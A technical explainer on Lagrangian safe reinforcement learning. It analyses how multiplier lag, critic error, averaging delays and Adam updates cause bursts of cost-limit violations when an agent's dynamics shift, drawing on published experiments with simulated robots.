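# Lagrange Multiplier Lag and Bursts of Constraint Violations After a Change of Dynamics

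## How a Lagrangian agent enforces a cost limit, and what changes when the dynamics change

In safe reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) through trial and error, to earn more reward for progress on its task while keeping cost, a measure of harm, within a limit. A common way to balance the two is to weight cost by a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when measured costs exceed the limit and falls when they stay below it. The multiplier therefore responds only to costs the agent has already incurred. If the physics of the environment changes abruptly during learning, the multiplier can be too small for the new conditions, and violations can continue until it rises enough.

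Picture a small robot that drives towards goals in an arena scattered with hazards. It earns reward for progress and pays one unit of cost for every time step it spends touching a hazard. Its limit is 25 units per episode of 1,000 steps. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, both used a limit of 25 in simulated tasks much like this one. Now suppose that halfway through training the floor becomes slippery. (That part is an illustration, not something either group tried.)

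The standard formal description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. The agent seeks a policy that maximises J, the expected reward per episode, subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the expected cost per episode. The limit applies to an average, so a single episode costing 60 does not violate it if enough others cost 10. The slippery floor is a dynamics shift because it changes the transition probabilities, but touching a hazard still costs one unit and the limit is still 25.

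### One training cycle

The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with an unconstrained one. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the objective in this form:

J − λ(J_C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training updates the policy to increase this quantity and the multiplier λ to decrease it. While J_C is above d, raising λ decreases the quantity, so λ keeps rising until the policy's cost falls to d. When J_C is below d, lowering λ decreases the quantity, so λ falls.

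In practice the agent repeats a short loop. The robot drives a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm averages their costs to estimate J_C. Say the average is 35. The excess cost, J_C − d, is then 10. Next comes the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d))

K_I is the integral gain, the amount by which λ changes per unit of excess cost. With K_I = 0.01, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's weights with a gradient step on J − λJ_C. This expression omits the limit d = 25 because it is a constant, so d affects the policy only through λ.

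One pass has a small effect. Stooke and colleagues divide the policy's gradient by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause excessively large steps. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes the same division in its code. Cost then has a share of λ/(1 + λ) in the update. If a batch exceeds its limit by 40% and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.6 as a result, that share rises from 33% to 37.5%.

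As long as λ never hits the floor at zero, it equals its starting value plus K_I times the running sum of excess costs. Control engineers call this integral control. Stooke and colleagues base their whole analysis on this similarity, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also starts from it. OmniSafe passes the multiplier's gradient through a general-purpose optimiser, so the step may not be proportional to the excess, depending on the optimiser. The nominal learning rate is then a poor guide to how fast λ moves.

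### The multiplier as a price

Tessler and colleagues train their agent on the penalised reward r − λc, where r is the reward and c the cost at each step, so λ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of cost. At λ = 0.5, the robot benefits from touching a hazard for one step whenever the short cut gains it more than half a unit of reward. At λ = 2, most short cuts gain too little reward to offset the penalty.

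The required multiplier is the value of λ at which the learned policy settles at the cost limit. It depends on how much reward the agent has to give up to avoid the last unit of cost, which nobody knows in advance. It also depends on units. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the required λ by ten.

While the average cost is below the limit, the multiplier λ falls. If the robot's cost averages 15, each update at K_I = 0.01 lowers λ by 0.1, so a multiplier of 0.6 reaches zero in six updates. Often the agent then takes more risks, costs climb back towards 25 and λ rises again. But sometimes the policy stays under the limit without a penalty, and then zero is the correct value for λ. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) reports such a case in a simulated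 walking robot trained under a limit on joint velocity, where the multiplier quickly fell to zero once the policy satisfied the limit.

Once the multiplier λ reaches zero, it stays there for as long as the agent remains comfortably within the cost limit. If conditions then worsen, λ has to rise from zero, whether the agent had been safe for ten updates or a thousand.

### Why the multiplier moves slowly

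One could try to avoid the problem by making λ very quick. The theory behind the method pulls the other way. Tessler and colleagues prove that the multiplier and policy converge, and their proof relies on step sizes η₁ for the multiplier and η₂ for the policy that satisfy three conditions:

- each sequence of step sizes sums to infinity, so that neither quantity stalls before reaching its destination;
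- the squared step sizes have a finite sum, so that sampling noise dies out;
- the ratio η₁/η₂ tends to zero, so that the multiplier becomes ever slower relative to the policy.

The last condition is the two-timescale assumption, that λ changes much more slowly than the policy. This gives the policy time to reach its best response to the current λ, so the measured cost shows whether λ is too high or too low. If both change at the same speed, the measured cost comes from a policy still adapting to an earlier λ, and the algorithm corrects λ using outdated evidence. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this assumption when analysing λ, treating the faster quantities as having already converged.

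Tessler and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the final policy respects the cost limit, but their result does not bound how many earlier policies exceed it. Stooke and colleagues conclude that many violating iterations may pass before the penalty takes full effect. Dai and colleagues add that a multiplier that has risen too far then overweights the constraint, and costs oscillate.

The proof also assumes that the CMDP stays the same, which a shift violates. Take η₁ = 1/k at update k, a textbook choice that fits the proof's conditions. Suppose the floor turns slippery, the excess stays at 10 and λ needs to rise by 1. The rise takes about ten updates if the shift comes at update 100, but about a thousand if it comes at update 10,000. An agent that followed the theory would therefore respond more slowly the longer it had trained. Deep agents mostly avoid this slowdown because their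 designers keep K_I constant, as in the update rule above, but the proof's conditions then no longer hold. Tuning still involves a compromise because, according to OmniSafe, a large initial λ or learning rate can mean low reward, and a small one can mean violations.

### Three effects of a slippery floor

Suppose the robot had settled at a cost of 25 with λ = 0.5. The floor then changes, and the next batch of episodes averages a cost of 45. The multiplier doesn't necessarily account for all 20 units of excess, because a change in dynamics has at least three separate effects.

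**The same policy incurs a different cost.** The robot brakes where it always did but now slides into the hazard. The policy's weights have not changed, and no value of λ could have prevented this first jump in cost, since λ acts only through later updates. Mankowitz and colleagues isolated the effect by training policies that met their constraints on ten tasks, then altering the simulated bodies without further learning. Average costs exceeded the threshold by more as the alterations grew. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same observation that a policy which satisfies its constraints in training may easily violate them in a real environment that differs.

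*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple bound on this effect. For a policy adapted to the old conditions, the probability of entering an unsafe state after the shift is at most α + Lδ, where α is the violation probability before the shift, δ is the size of the shift, and L measures how sensitive safety is to the conditions. The bound has no multiplier term, and it holds if transitions and costs vary smoothly with the conditions. Because it is only an upper bound, it does not establish that violations will rise, and L is hard to know for a real robot.

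On the dry floor, cutting the expected cost from 26 to 25 might have reduced the reward by 0.5. On the slippery floor, the robot has to take a much wider detour to make the same cut, which reduces the reward by 0.9. The required multiplier therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplier lag is the delay until the actual λ reaches this new value. Until then, even a policy that has adapted perfectly to the current λ will settle above the limit.

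But the required λ need not rise. If ice makes fast driving useless as well as dangerous, short cuts gain the robot less reward than before, and a lower λ may be enough. Or the required λ may hardly change, in which case the old value is still fine and the robot only needs practice on the new surface. So a jump in cost is not by itself evidence that λ is too small.

Tessler and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much the required multiplier can vary with a robot's body and physics. They trained six simulated robots with fixed multipliers and a target of keeping average torque below 25%. At λ = 0.1, the swimmer used 32.8% and the humanoid 28.5%, both over the target, while the other four robots used between 13.6% and 16.6%. These are different robots with different rewards, so the spread is surely wider than a change of friction would produce in one robot. Still, it shows that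 a multiplier that works for one set of dynamics may not work for another.

The required multiplier may also not exist. If the floor is so slick that every policy the robot can reach has a cost above 25, λ rises indefinitely, or until it hits a cap set by the designer.

**The critics become inaccurate.** The policy's gradient relies on critics, which are learned predictors of how much reward and cost will follow from a given state. These critics were trained on the dry floor, where a state one metre from a hazard at full speed was harmless, so the cost critic still predicts little cost there. The multiplier's update avoids this error because it uses the measured costs of whole episodes. But even a correct λ penalises the wrong manoeuvres when the policy update multiplies it by a wrong cost estimate.

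The design of the critics can make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues train a single critic on the combined signal r − λc, so every change in λ makes its old estimates wrong, even if the floor stays the same. Stooke and colleagues keep separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. The algorithm can then apply a new value of λ immediately when it combines their estimates, though each critic still has to learn the new dynamics.

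Cost bursts also occur in agents that have no slowly adapting multiplier, so multiplier lag is not necessary for a burst. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained agents through sequences of abrupt changes. In one sequence, a simulated running robot loses or regains a leg every million time steps while its speed cap stays at about 3.2 metres per second. The three methods they plotted all had more violations at the start of each new task, although the safety constraints had not changed. One method ignores cost, another applies a fixed penalty of 5 per unit of cost, and the third, constrained policy optimization (CPO), computes a new constrained policy step at each update. None of them has a λ that adapts gradually across updates. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the unchanged policy from that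 of the outdated critics.

### When the multiplier can matter at all

Multiplier lag can cause violations only if λ still influences the agent's actions. In an ordinary Lagrangian agent, λ does so only by entering the policy's gradient, which changes the weights that determine the actions. The policy network takes only the state as input. When training ends, the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues returns only the policy's weights.

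If an engineer freezes the robot's weights and then sends it onto ice, λ has no effect on what the robot does. Even if λ were still computed from the robot's costs and rose from 0.5 to 50, the robot's actions would not change. Any violations come from the unchanged policy running under new dynamics. The same is true of the walking robot of Mankowitz and colleagues, whose multiplier had fallen to zero in training and whose policy then violated its constraint on bodies with a different thigh length. Raising λ at test time would not have prevented those violations.

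The multiplier's history still matters to a frozen policy, because the values of λ during training affected how far below the cost limit the policy stays. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore updated λ using the worst cost estimate across several altered simulations. On altered bodies not used in training, one algorithm trained this way exceeded its threshold by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.18 for its ordinary counterpart. In the walker task, the robust agents stayed well below the limit even in the unaltered simulation, which Mankowitz and colleagues describe as possibly over-conservative. Making λ respond faster would not replace this training, because a frozen policy cannot adapt to changes in λ.

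An agent can also fall anywhere between a frozen policy and a fully learning one. If it keeps training with a tiny policy learning rate, the multiplier can still affect its behaviour in principle, but the delay between a change in λ and the change in behaviour, the policy lag, may be so long that the speed of λ hardly matters. A policy that takes the multiplier as an input is the exception, because it can change its behaviour with λ even when its weights are fixed.

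## Estimating the size and length of the violation burst

Both *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) list a slow multiplier among the method's weaknesses. The amount of violation to expect from it can be partly calculated.

Under the ordinary update, λ equals its starting value plus K_I times the running sum of excess costs. That sum is the net excess, so rearranging gives

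net excess = (final λ − initial λ) / K_I

The formula holds as long as λ never reaches zero or a cap. It gives the net excess in cost-unit updates, where one cost-unit update is one unit of excess cost lasting for one update. If the required multiplier rises by 10 and K_I is 0.01, the net excess is 1,000 cost-unit updates by the time λ has settled. This total does not depend on the policy's learning rate, the quality of the critics or the path λ took to its new value.

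Multiplying this by the number of episodes per update gives the number of extra time steps the robot spends touching hazards. For example, 1,000 cost-unit updates come to 20,000 extra time steps if the robot drives 20 episodes between updates, or 2,000 if it drives two.

Net excess can badly understate the harm, because periods below the limit cancel periods above it. Suppose the required multiplier is the same before and after the floor turns slippery. Then λ ends where it began and the net excess is zero, even if the robot kept crashing for ten updates while its policy adapted. The update rule guarantees only that an equal total shortfall below the limit follows. Gross violation counts only the excess above the limit, so it is usually the better measure of damage.

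When the robot's required multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its net excess is 40 with K_I = 0.01. Its cost starts 20 units over the limit, so λ reaches 0.9 after two updates. If the policy takes longer than that to adapt, its cost is still over the limit and λ keeps rising past 0.9. λ comes back down only when the cost falls below the limit. The identity doesn't determine how far λ overshoots, because that depends on how fast the policy responds.

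### A model with one policy parameter

Suppose a single number θ describes the policy, with a higher θ meaning faster and riskier driving. This is an idealisation, and a drastic one for a neural network. More speed earns more reward, but with diminishing returns, so the reward's slope is r − aθ. Each unit of θ adds c units of cost. Training moves θ up the slope of reward minus λ times cost, and moves λ by the ordinary rule:

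θ' = η(r − aθ − cλ)

λ' = K_I e

Here e is the excess cost, a prime stands for the change per update, treated as continuous, and η is the policy's step size. Since e rises by c for each unit of θ, e' = cθ'. Differentiating once more gives e'' = cη(−aθ' − cλ'), and substituting e'/c for θ' and K_I e for λ' leaves an equation in the excess cost alone:

e'' + aη e' + ηc²K_I e = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with drag, where ηc²K_I acts as the stiffness and aη as the drag coefficient. K_I appears only in the stiffness, so a faster multiplier pulls cost back harder without adding drag.

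The system has a natural frequency of c√(ηK_I) radians per update and a damping ratio of (a/2c)√(η/K_I). If the damping ratio is at least 1, which means K_I ≤ a²η/(4c²), cost returns to the limit without crossing it. Otherwise, cost overshoots and oscillates.

An engineer can't read a, c or η directly from a deep network, but can in principle measure two combinations of them. The first, G = c²/a, is the amount by which the settled cost falls when λ rises by one unit. The second, T = 1/(aη), is the number of updates the policy takes to complete about 63% of its response to a new λ. The boundary then becomes K_I = 1/(4GT), so a policy that responds slowly to λ, or is very sensitive to it, needs a slower multiplier to avoid oscillating.

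*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also treats cost as a second-order system, but groups everything except λ into one unknown, time-varying term. This is more accurate for a deep agent, whose effective a and c drift as it learns, but treating them as fixed lets us calculate a burst.

### A worked example

Let a = c = 1 and η = 0.1, so G is 1 and T is 10 updates. The agent has settled at a cost of 25 when the floor changes and the same policy's cost jumps to 35. For the cost to return to 25, θ has to fall by 10, which requires λ to rise by 10. At the moment of the jump, e is 10 and e' is zero, because the policy is still in balance with the old λ.

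| K_I | Updates until cost stays within 1 unit of the limit | Deepest dip below the limit | Net excess | Gross violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 216 | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.025 | about 78 | none | 400 | 400 |
| 0.1 | about 47 | about 1.6 | 100 | about 136 |

At K_I = 0.01, cost returns slowly to the limit and never crosses it, so the net and gross violations are equal. The excess takes about 74 updates to halve. The middle row is the boundary case, where cost returns as quickly as it can without overshooting.

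At K_I = 0.1, cost returns to 25 after about 24 updates, and this first burst totals about 130 cost-unit updates. By then λ has risen by 13, although 10 would have been enough. The surplus pushes cost to about 1.6 below the limit around update 36. This dip cancels about 35 cost-unit updates in total, and a few progressively smaller swings bring the net total to 100. λ peaks when cost crosses the limit, because λ keeps rising while cost is above it. Stooke and colleagues describe this 90-degree phase shift as characteristic of badly tuned integral control.

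The oscillating agent therefore has a much smaller gross violation than the smooth one, 136 against 1,000. In this model, the long, slow return is much worse than overshoot, although overshoot looks alarming on a training curve. At K_I = 1 the model's gross violation is still about 71, with a dip of 6 units, and no K_I brings it below about 64. The remaining violation comes from policy lag, since θ takes time to move however large λ is.

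If the slippery robot's whole excess of 20 comes from the gap of 0.4 in λ, and T is again 10 updates, then G = 50 and the boundary is K_I = 0.0005. The robot's gain of 0.01 is twenty times that. The model predicts a first burst that lasts about eight updates and totals 99 cost-unit updates, with λ peaking near 1.5 although 0.9 would be enough. Cost then dips almost 10 units under the limit. The same gain of 0.01 can therefore be slow for one agent and fast for another, depending on G and T.

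These figures are estimates of scale. The model leaves out safeguards found in real policy updates, such as a cap on how far the policy can move in one update, or division by 1 + λ, which makes each further unit of λ matter less once λ is large.

### Platt and Barr's damped mass

The oscillator is a special case of a much older result. In *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), Platt and Barr studied neural networks that minimise a function f while holding a constraint function g at zero. Gradient descent on both the network's state and the multiplier λ fails because the solution is a saddle point, and descent moves λ away from it. Platt and Barr reversed the sign of the multiplier's equation, so that λ rises at rate g, and combined the state and multiplier equations into a single equation for the motion of a damped mass.

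The damping there is a matrix, the second derivatives of f plus λ times those of g. If it is positive definite (roughly, if it resists motion in every direction) and the state stays bounded, the system loses energy until it settles on the constraint. In the one-parameter model, the matrix is the single number a. Cost is linear in θ, so its second derivative is zero and the damping comes from the curvature of the reward. If reward were linear too, a would be zero and cost would oscillate around the limit forever, at any K_I.

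Platt and Barr saw something similar. When they used the basic method to recover a codeword from a noisy signal, a task with a linear objective, it produced undamped oscillations. They stopped the oscillations by adding a penalty on the square of the constraint. A coefficient of 0.2 was enough, and any value between 0.02 and 2.0 worked.

They also describe how, as the constraint is scaled up by a factor k, damped oscillations appear, then their frequency rises and convergence takes longer. In the model, this scaling is the same as multiplying K_I by k². The model also produces the oscillations and the rise in frequency, but not the slower convergence. Past the boundary, its oscillations decay at the rate aη/2 regardless of K_I.

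Their analysis assumes a fixed constraint, but Platt also built circuits in which the constraint moved. *Constraint Methods*, his doctoral thesis, describes one that minimises a quadratic function of two voltages while keeping a weighted sum of them at a target. A third voltage acts as λ. The target was a square wave, and the circuit followed it reasonably well. When Platt reduced the capacitance that governs the speed of λ, which is equivalent to raising K_I, the damping stayed the same and the circuit rang after each jump, as the oscillator equation predicts.

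A second circuit contained a flip-flop, which gave the objective two separate minima. Platt varied the target smoothly, but at certain points the best state jumped from one minimum to the other. At each jump, the constraint failed briefly until the circuit gradually enforced it again. This suggests that a learning agent can have a burst of violations even when the dynamics change gradually. If the floor slowly gets slicker, the best route may at some point switch from the short cut to the detour.

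These measurements show a multiplier catching up after a sudden change, but in circuits that are very different from a deep agent. The circuits measured their constraint continuously, and the change was to the target rather than the dynamics.

### Delays in measuring cost

The model assumes that λ responds to the current cost. A reinforcement learning agent learns its cost late. Suppose the multiplier reacts to the excess τ updates ago. For small τ, e(t − τ) is approximately e − τe', and putting this into the equation changes the drag from aη to

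η(a − c²K_Iτ)

Delay reduces damping, especially when the gain is high. In the example at K_I = 0.1, a delay of two updates deepens the dip from about 1.6 units to 2.6 and raises gross violation from about 136 to 158. The net excess stays at 100 because the multiplier still eventually accumulates every unit of violation. At a delay of around 12 updates, the swings begin to grow instead of dying out. At K_I = 0.01, this happens at a delay of nearly 150 updates. At K_I = 1, a delay of one update is enough, so very high gains lose most of the advantage they have in the ideal model.

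Part of the delay arises because an episode's total cost is known only when it ends. Batching the updates adds more. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated cars with OmniSafe and updated the multiplier once every 20,000 environment steps. At that rate, a robot in an arena with 1,000-step episodes would complete 20 episodes on the new floor before λ changed. If each episode went 10 units over the limit, the robot would already have spent 200 extra time steps in contact with hazards.

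Averaging also delays the multiplier's response. OmniSafe's code for PPO-Lagrangian (the Lagrangian method combined with proximal policy optimization, a common way of updating policies) sets the multiplier from the logged mean episode cost. Tetteh and Fleming describe the logged cost as a mean over the last 100 completed episodes. With 20 episodes per update, the window covers five updates. A jump of 10 units then reaches the multiplier as an excess of 2, then 4, 6, 8 and finally 10, an average delay of two updates.

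Smaller batches can make this worse. An older version of OmniSafe's guide has an example with 2,048 steps per update, or about two episodes. If the window stays at 100 episodes, it covers about 49 updates, enough in the model to make the K_I = 0.1 agent oscillate with growing swings. More frequent updates reduce the number of bad episodes per cost-unit update, as the identity implies, but only if the averaging window shrinks with them.

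The order of updates also matters slightly, because updating λ before training the policy shortens the delay by one update. The PPO-Lagrangian code uses this order, whereas OmniSafe's guide places the λ update after all the policy updates.

### When λ reaches zero or a cap

The floor at zero discards some of λ's decreases, so the identity overstates the net excess by their total divided by K_I.

The floor at zero helps safety. Suppose an agent sits 10 units under its limit for 1,000 updates at K_I = 0.01. Without the floor, λ would sink to −100, and after a shift it would take 1,000 updates at 10 units over the limit to get back to zero. Control engineers call this windup. With the floor, λ starts at zero and needs 90 cost-unit updates to reach 0.9, compared with 40 when it starts at 0.5, as in the earlier example.

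A cap on λ can make the violation permanent. OmniSafe accepts an optional upper bound on λ, and Tetteh and Fleming set one of 2.0 for two of the algorithms they compared. If the required multiplier is above the cap, λ can't reach it, and in the model the cost stays G units above the limit for each missing unit of λ. If a burst levels off above the limit while λ is at its cap, the cause is the cap rather than lag, and updating λ faster won't help.

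### Multipliers updated by Adam

The identity and the oscillator both apply only when the multiplier's steps are proportional to the excess. OmniSafe's reference page *Lagrange Multiplier* gives this additive rule, but the steps no longer follow it if the user chooses Adam, the standard optimiser for training neural networks. Tetteh and Fleming used Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. The guide to SafePO, a separate library, gives the same optimiser and rate, with an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a cost limit of 25.

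Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. For the multiplier the gradient is simply the excess cost, up to its sign. Each step is

learning rate × m/√v

with a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. Under the usual settings m gives a weight of 0.1 to the newest value and v a weight of 0.001, so m remembers about ten updates and v about a thousand.

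On the first update the size of the violation cancels out, so the ratio is 1 or −1. In Tetteh and Fleming's logs, two runs had first-epoch violations of 45.45 and 150.40, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both, even though one violation was more than three times the other.

Adam's later steps depend on the history of the excess. Suppose the excess has been close to zero for thousands of updates and then jumps to a constant value. The average m responds to the change much sooner than v does, so Adam's formula gives a first step of about 3.2 learning rates after the jump. The steps grow to about 6.6 learning rates around the twelfth update, then shrink. Adam therefore responds quickly to a jump after a long calm period.

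However, the calm has to be long, and the excess has to vary little during it. The steps peak at about 3.2 learning rates after 250 quiet updates, and at about 1.6 after 50. If the excess has been swinging by as much as the new violation, v is already large, so the first step is only a tenth of a learning rate and later steps approach a full learning rate. If the past swings were twice as large as the violation, the steps never get much beyond half a learning rate.

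Real training histories look more like the noisy case. Across 8,572 epochs from 189 of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, the median absolute gap between cost and limit was 15.2 units. Changes in λ stayed below 0.046 per epoch at a learning rate of 0.035 and below 0.082 at a rate of 0.07, or at most about 1.3 times the learning rate. None of these runs had a mid-training shift, and most lasted about 50 epochs, so they provide little evidence about a sudden jump after a long calm period.

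An agent's cost can also be steady while the gradients for λ stay far from zero. If the cost sits 10 units under the limit with λ at zero, every gradient pushes λ down. The floor holds λ at zero, but m, Adam's running average of the gradients, stays negative. When the cost jumps to 10 units over the limit, m remains negative for six more updates, so λ does not rise until the seventh. At 20,000 steps per update, λ stays at zero for 120,000 steps despite the violation. This delay follows from the update rule, but there seems to be no published measurement of it.

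For the slippery robot λ has to rise by 0.4. Assume that the excess stays constant while it does so:

- at one learning rate per update, the rise takes 12 updates, or 240,000 environment steps;
- after 250 quiet updates it takes about 6 updates, or 120,000 steps;
- after a history of swings twice the size of the violation it takes about 32 updates, or 640,000 steps.

The noisy case would take up well over half of the training in a run of a million steps, the length Tetteh and Fleming mostly used. With 2,048 steps per update, the 12 updates would need only about 25,000 steps.

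Under Adam, the required change in λ determines roughly how long the burst lasts, whereas under the ordinary rule it determines the net excess summed over updates. For example, the FSRL library does not use Adam, and its default integral gain is 0.0005. With its proportional and derivative terms switched off, λ rises by 0.4 once the summed excess reaches 800 cost units. That takes 40 updates at a steady excess of 20 and 8 updates at a steady excess of 100, while Adam takes about 12 in both cases.

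## What experiments show about overshoot in deep agents

Deep agents overshoot their cost limits and oscillate around them even when their environment never changes. Stooke and colleagues saw the cost and multiplier swing throughout training in some runs. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, agents with the ordinary update had violation rates between 47% and 90% while training on four vehicle tasks. The closest look at λ itself is in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). They trained a simulated robot that moves on a flat floor by turning and pushing itself forwards or backwards. They used four tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark: circling within boundaries (Circle1), driving to a target (Goal1), activating buttons (Button1) and pushing an object to a target (Push1).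 The cost limit was 25 in the main runs.

### Measuring the required multiplier

To find the multiplier each task needs, Spoor and colleagues switched off the automatic update and trained agents at fixed values of λ. They tried 25 values per task, ranging from 0 to 2 for Circle1 and from 0 to 8 for Button1. They trained with ten random seeds at each value, for 10 million steps per run, which came to about a thousand runs across four tasks. They then plotted the return (total reward per episode) and the cost over the last 5% of training against λ, and called the result a λ-profile. The point where the cost curve crosses the limit of 25 directly measures the required multiplier.

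The crossing point differs in every task. It rises from Circle1 through Goal1 to Button1, then drops for Push1, which Spoor and colleagues consider the hardest, so a task's difficulty does not reliably predict it. Some of the variation may only reflect units, because Spoor and colleagues did not rescale the rewards. But the agents were also very sensitive to λ within a single task, where the units are constant. They broke the limit when λ was below the crossing point, and their return kept falling as λ rose above it.

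Spoor and colleagues also plotted return against cost and got an almost straight line in the tasks they tested, which may help explain both this sensitivity and the oscillations. On a straight line, every extra unit of cost earns the same extra reward. An agent then gains from taking more risk when λ is below that rate and from taking less when λ is above it, so a small change in λ can cause a large change in cost. In the one-parameter model, a straight line also means no damping, although that model is very simple. They say it is unclear whether the straight lines come from how these tasks define reward and cost.

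Spoor and colleagues kept the physics of each task constant, so their λ-profiles show that the required multiplier varies between tasks, but not how far it moves when the dynamics change. Profiles for the same task on a dry and a slippery floor would show how far it moves.

### Swings in λ and in cost

In a second set of runs, which lasted more than 20 million steps and used six seeds, Spoor and colleagues compared two automatic updates of λ, the ordinary one with a learning rate of 0.035 and PID control. PID control sets λ from the present excess cost, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. They set the gain on the rate of change to zero and the other two gains to 0.0001, which makes it PI control.

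The ordinary update made λ oscillate noticeably, while PI control moved it much more smoothly. But a smoother λ did not always mean fewer violations:

| Task | Time over the limit, ordinary update | Time over the limit, PI control | Best return, ordinary update | Best return, PI control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | never reached the limit | 18.76 | none |
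| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The percentages count the time steps over the limit after the agent first reached it, so they are an awkward measure of overshoot. An agent whose cost fluctuates evenly around the limit of 25 is over it half the time, whatever the size of the swings, so 44.7% could mean small swings or large ones. The count also leaves out the period before the agent first reaches the limit, when a slow multiplier would do the most harm. Gross violation would measure the size of the swings and include that early period.

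Close-up plots from 20 million steps onwards show unstable costs near the limit under both updates, even though λ was much steadier under PI control. Some of the variation in cost therefore probably comes from the policy's own learning. The plotted curves are smoothed averages over six seeds. Averaging flattens swings that are out of step, so individual agents may have oscillated more than the curves suggest.

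It is also doubtful that the proportional term, the part of PI control that responds to the present excess, made λ steadier. With a gain of 0.0001, an excess of 25 adds only 0.0025 to λ. The integral gain is just as small, so a steady excess of 25 would need about 400 updates to raise λ to 1, or 8 million steps if λ is updated once per 20,000-step epoch. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.035, the setting in Tetteh and Fleming's runs, λ would reach 1 in about 29 updates. The PI agent's λ may therefore have been steadier mainly because the gains were too small to change it much.

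The same arithmetic may explain why the PI agent never reached the limit on Goal1. Raising λ to 4 at a steady excess of 25 would take 32 million steps, and Spoor and colleagues tried fixed multipliers as high as 7.5 on that task. They tested only this one combination of gains, so their results don't show that a well-tuned PID update would fail. They conclude that PID control needs careful tuning for each task.

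Two papers from 2026 give an idea of how much the outcome can vary between agents. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* logs the multiplier during training. In its runs, cost fell back below the limit after about 0.4 million interactions, and the multiplier then decayed and settled. The cost predictor in those runs was accurate. The paper also constructs a counterexample in which the policy's gradient does not account for cost, so the multiplier's update cannot correct the policy, however accurately it measures the violation.

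*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports much worse behaviour. Its Lagrangian agents choose how long to wait between control actions, and their multiplier has an integral gain of 0.01. On a pendulum task, the best saved policy had a violation rate of 7.95%, while the policies at the end of training averaged 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 percentage points. That standard deviation is nearly the maximum possible for this mean, so most of the final policies must have violated the constraint either almost always or almost never. On a simulated quadrotor, the rate rose from 35.40% for the best saved policy to 59.35% for the final one. Someone who evaluates only a single run or the best saved policy could easily miss the problem.

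### Why automatic updates can beat the best fixed multiplier

Fixing λ from the start may not be the best choice, even when the required value is known. Spoor and colleagues found that the ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed λ on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned a higher return on Button1 and Push1.

They attribute the advantage to the order in which the agent learns. The automatic λ starts at 0.001, so the agent first learns to earn reward with almost no regard for cost. λ then rises and pushes the cost back towards the limit. With λ fixed at its required value, the agent is cautious from the first step and its return grows more gradually. Early caution could hurt because an untrained robot rarely reaches the button but is already penalized for every hazard it touches. A full penalty may therefore discourage it from moving before it has learned that moving can earn reward.

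This explanation fits the training curves, but testing it directly would require, for example, giving the fixed λ to an agent that has already learned the task. The Push1 agents also had not fully converged after 10 million steps, so those with the fixed multiplier might still have caught up with more training.

Multiplier lag can therefore help at the start of training, although it also leads to early violations. The start of a run is the closest these experiments come to a sudden rise in the required multiplier, since λ begins near zero and has to climb to the value the task needs. But this is only loosely comparable to a dynamics shift. A robot that meets a slippery floor halfway through training already knows how to earn reward, so it has less to gain from a period when violations are lightly penalized.

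Spoor and colleagues question whether Lagrangian methods should aim for few violations during training. These methods are only meant to approach the limit eventually, so one could instead deploy the best policy found during training. This argument works for training in a simulator, but not for a robot that keeps learning on a real floor, where each violation does damage.

Lag also seems to affect costs during training more than final costs. When Spoor and colleagues trained agents with the ordinary update under cost limits from 10 to 200, costs approached the limit each time.

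### Physics that changes every episode

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, varied the physics while training two simulated robots, Point and Car, in the same four kinds of task. At the start of every episode, they rescaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in their main training runs. They gave the agents these factors as inputs, so an agent under half the normal gravity received 0.5. For comparison, they trained agents under one constant set of physical parameters.

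For the Point robot, return fell from 25.87 with fixed physics to 16.49 with varying physics, while cost rose from 18.0 to 38.41. Kwon and colleagues describe these as aggregated totals across training, but their size suggests averages per episode. In the same paper, the PPO-Lagrangian agent violated the constraint on 3.35% of steps in the Point robot's Goal task, or about 34 units of cost in a 1,000-step episode.

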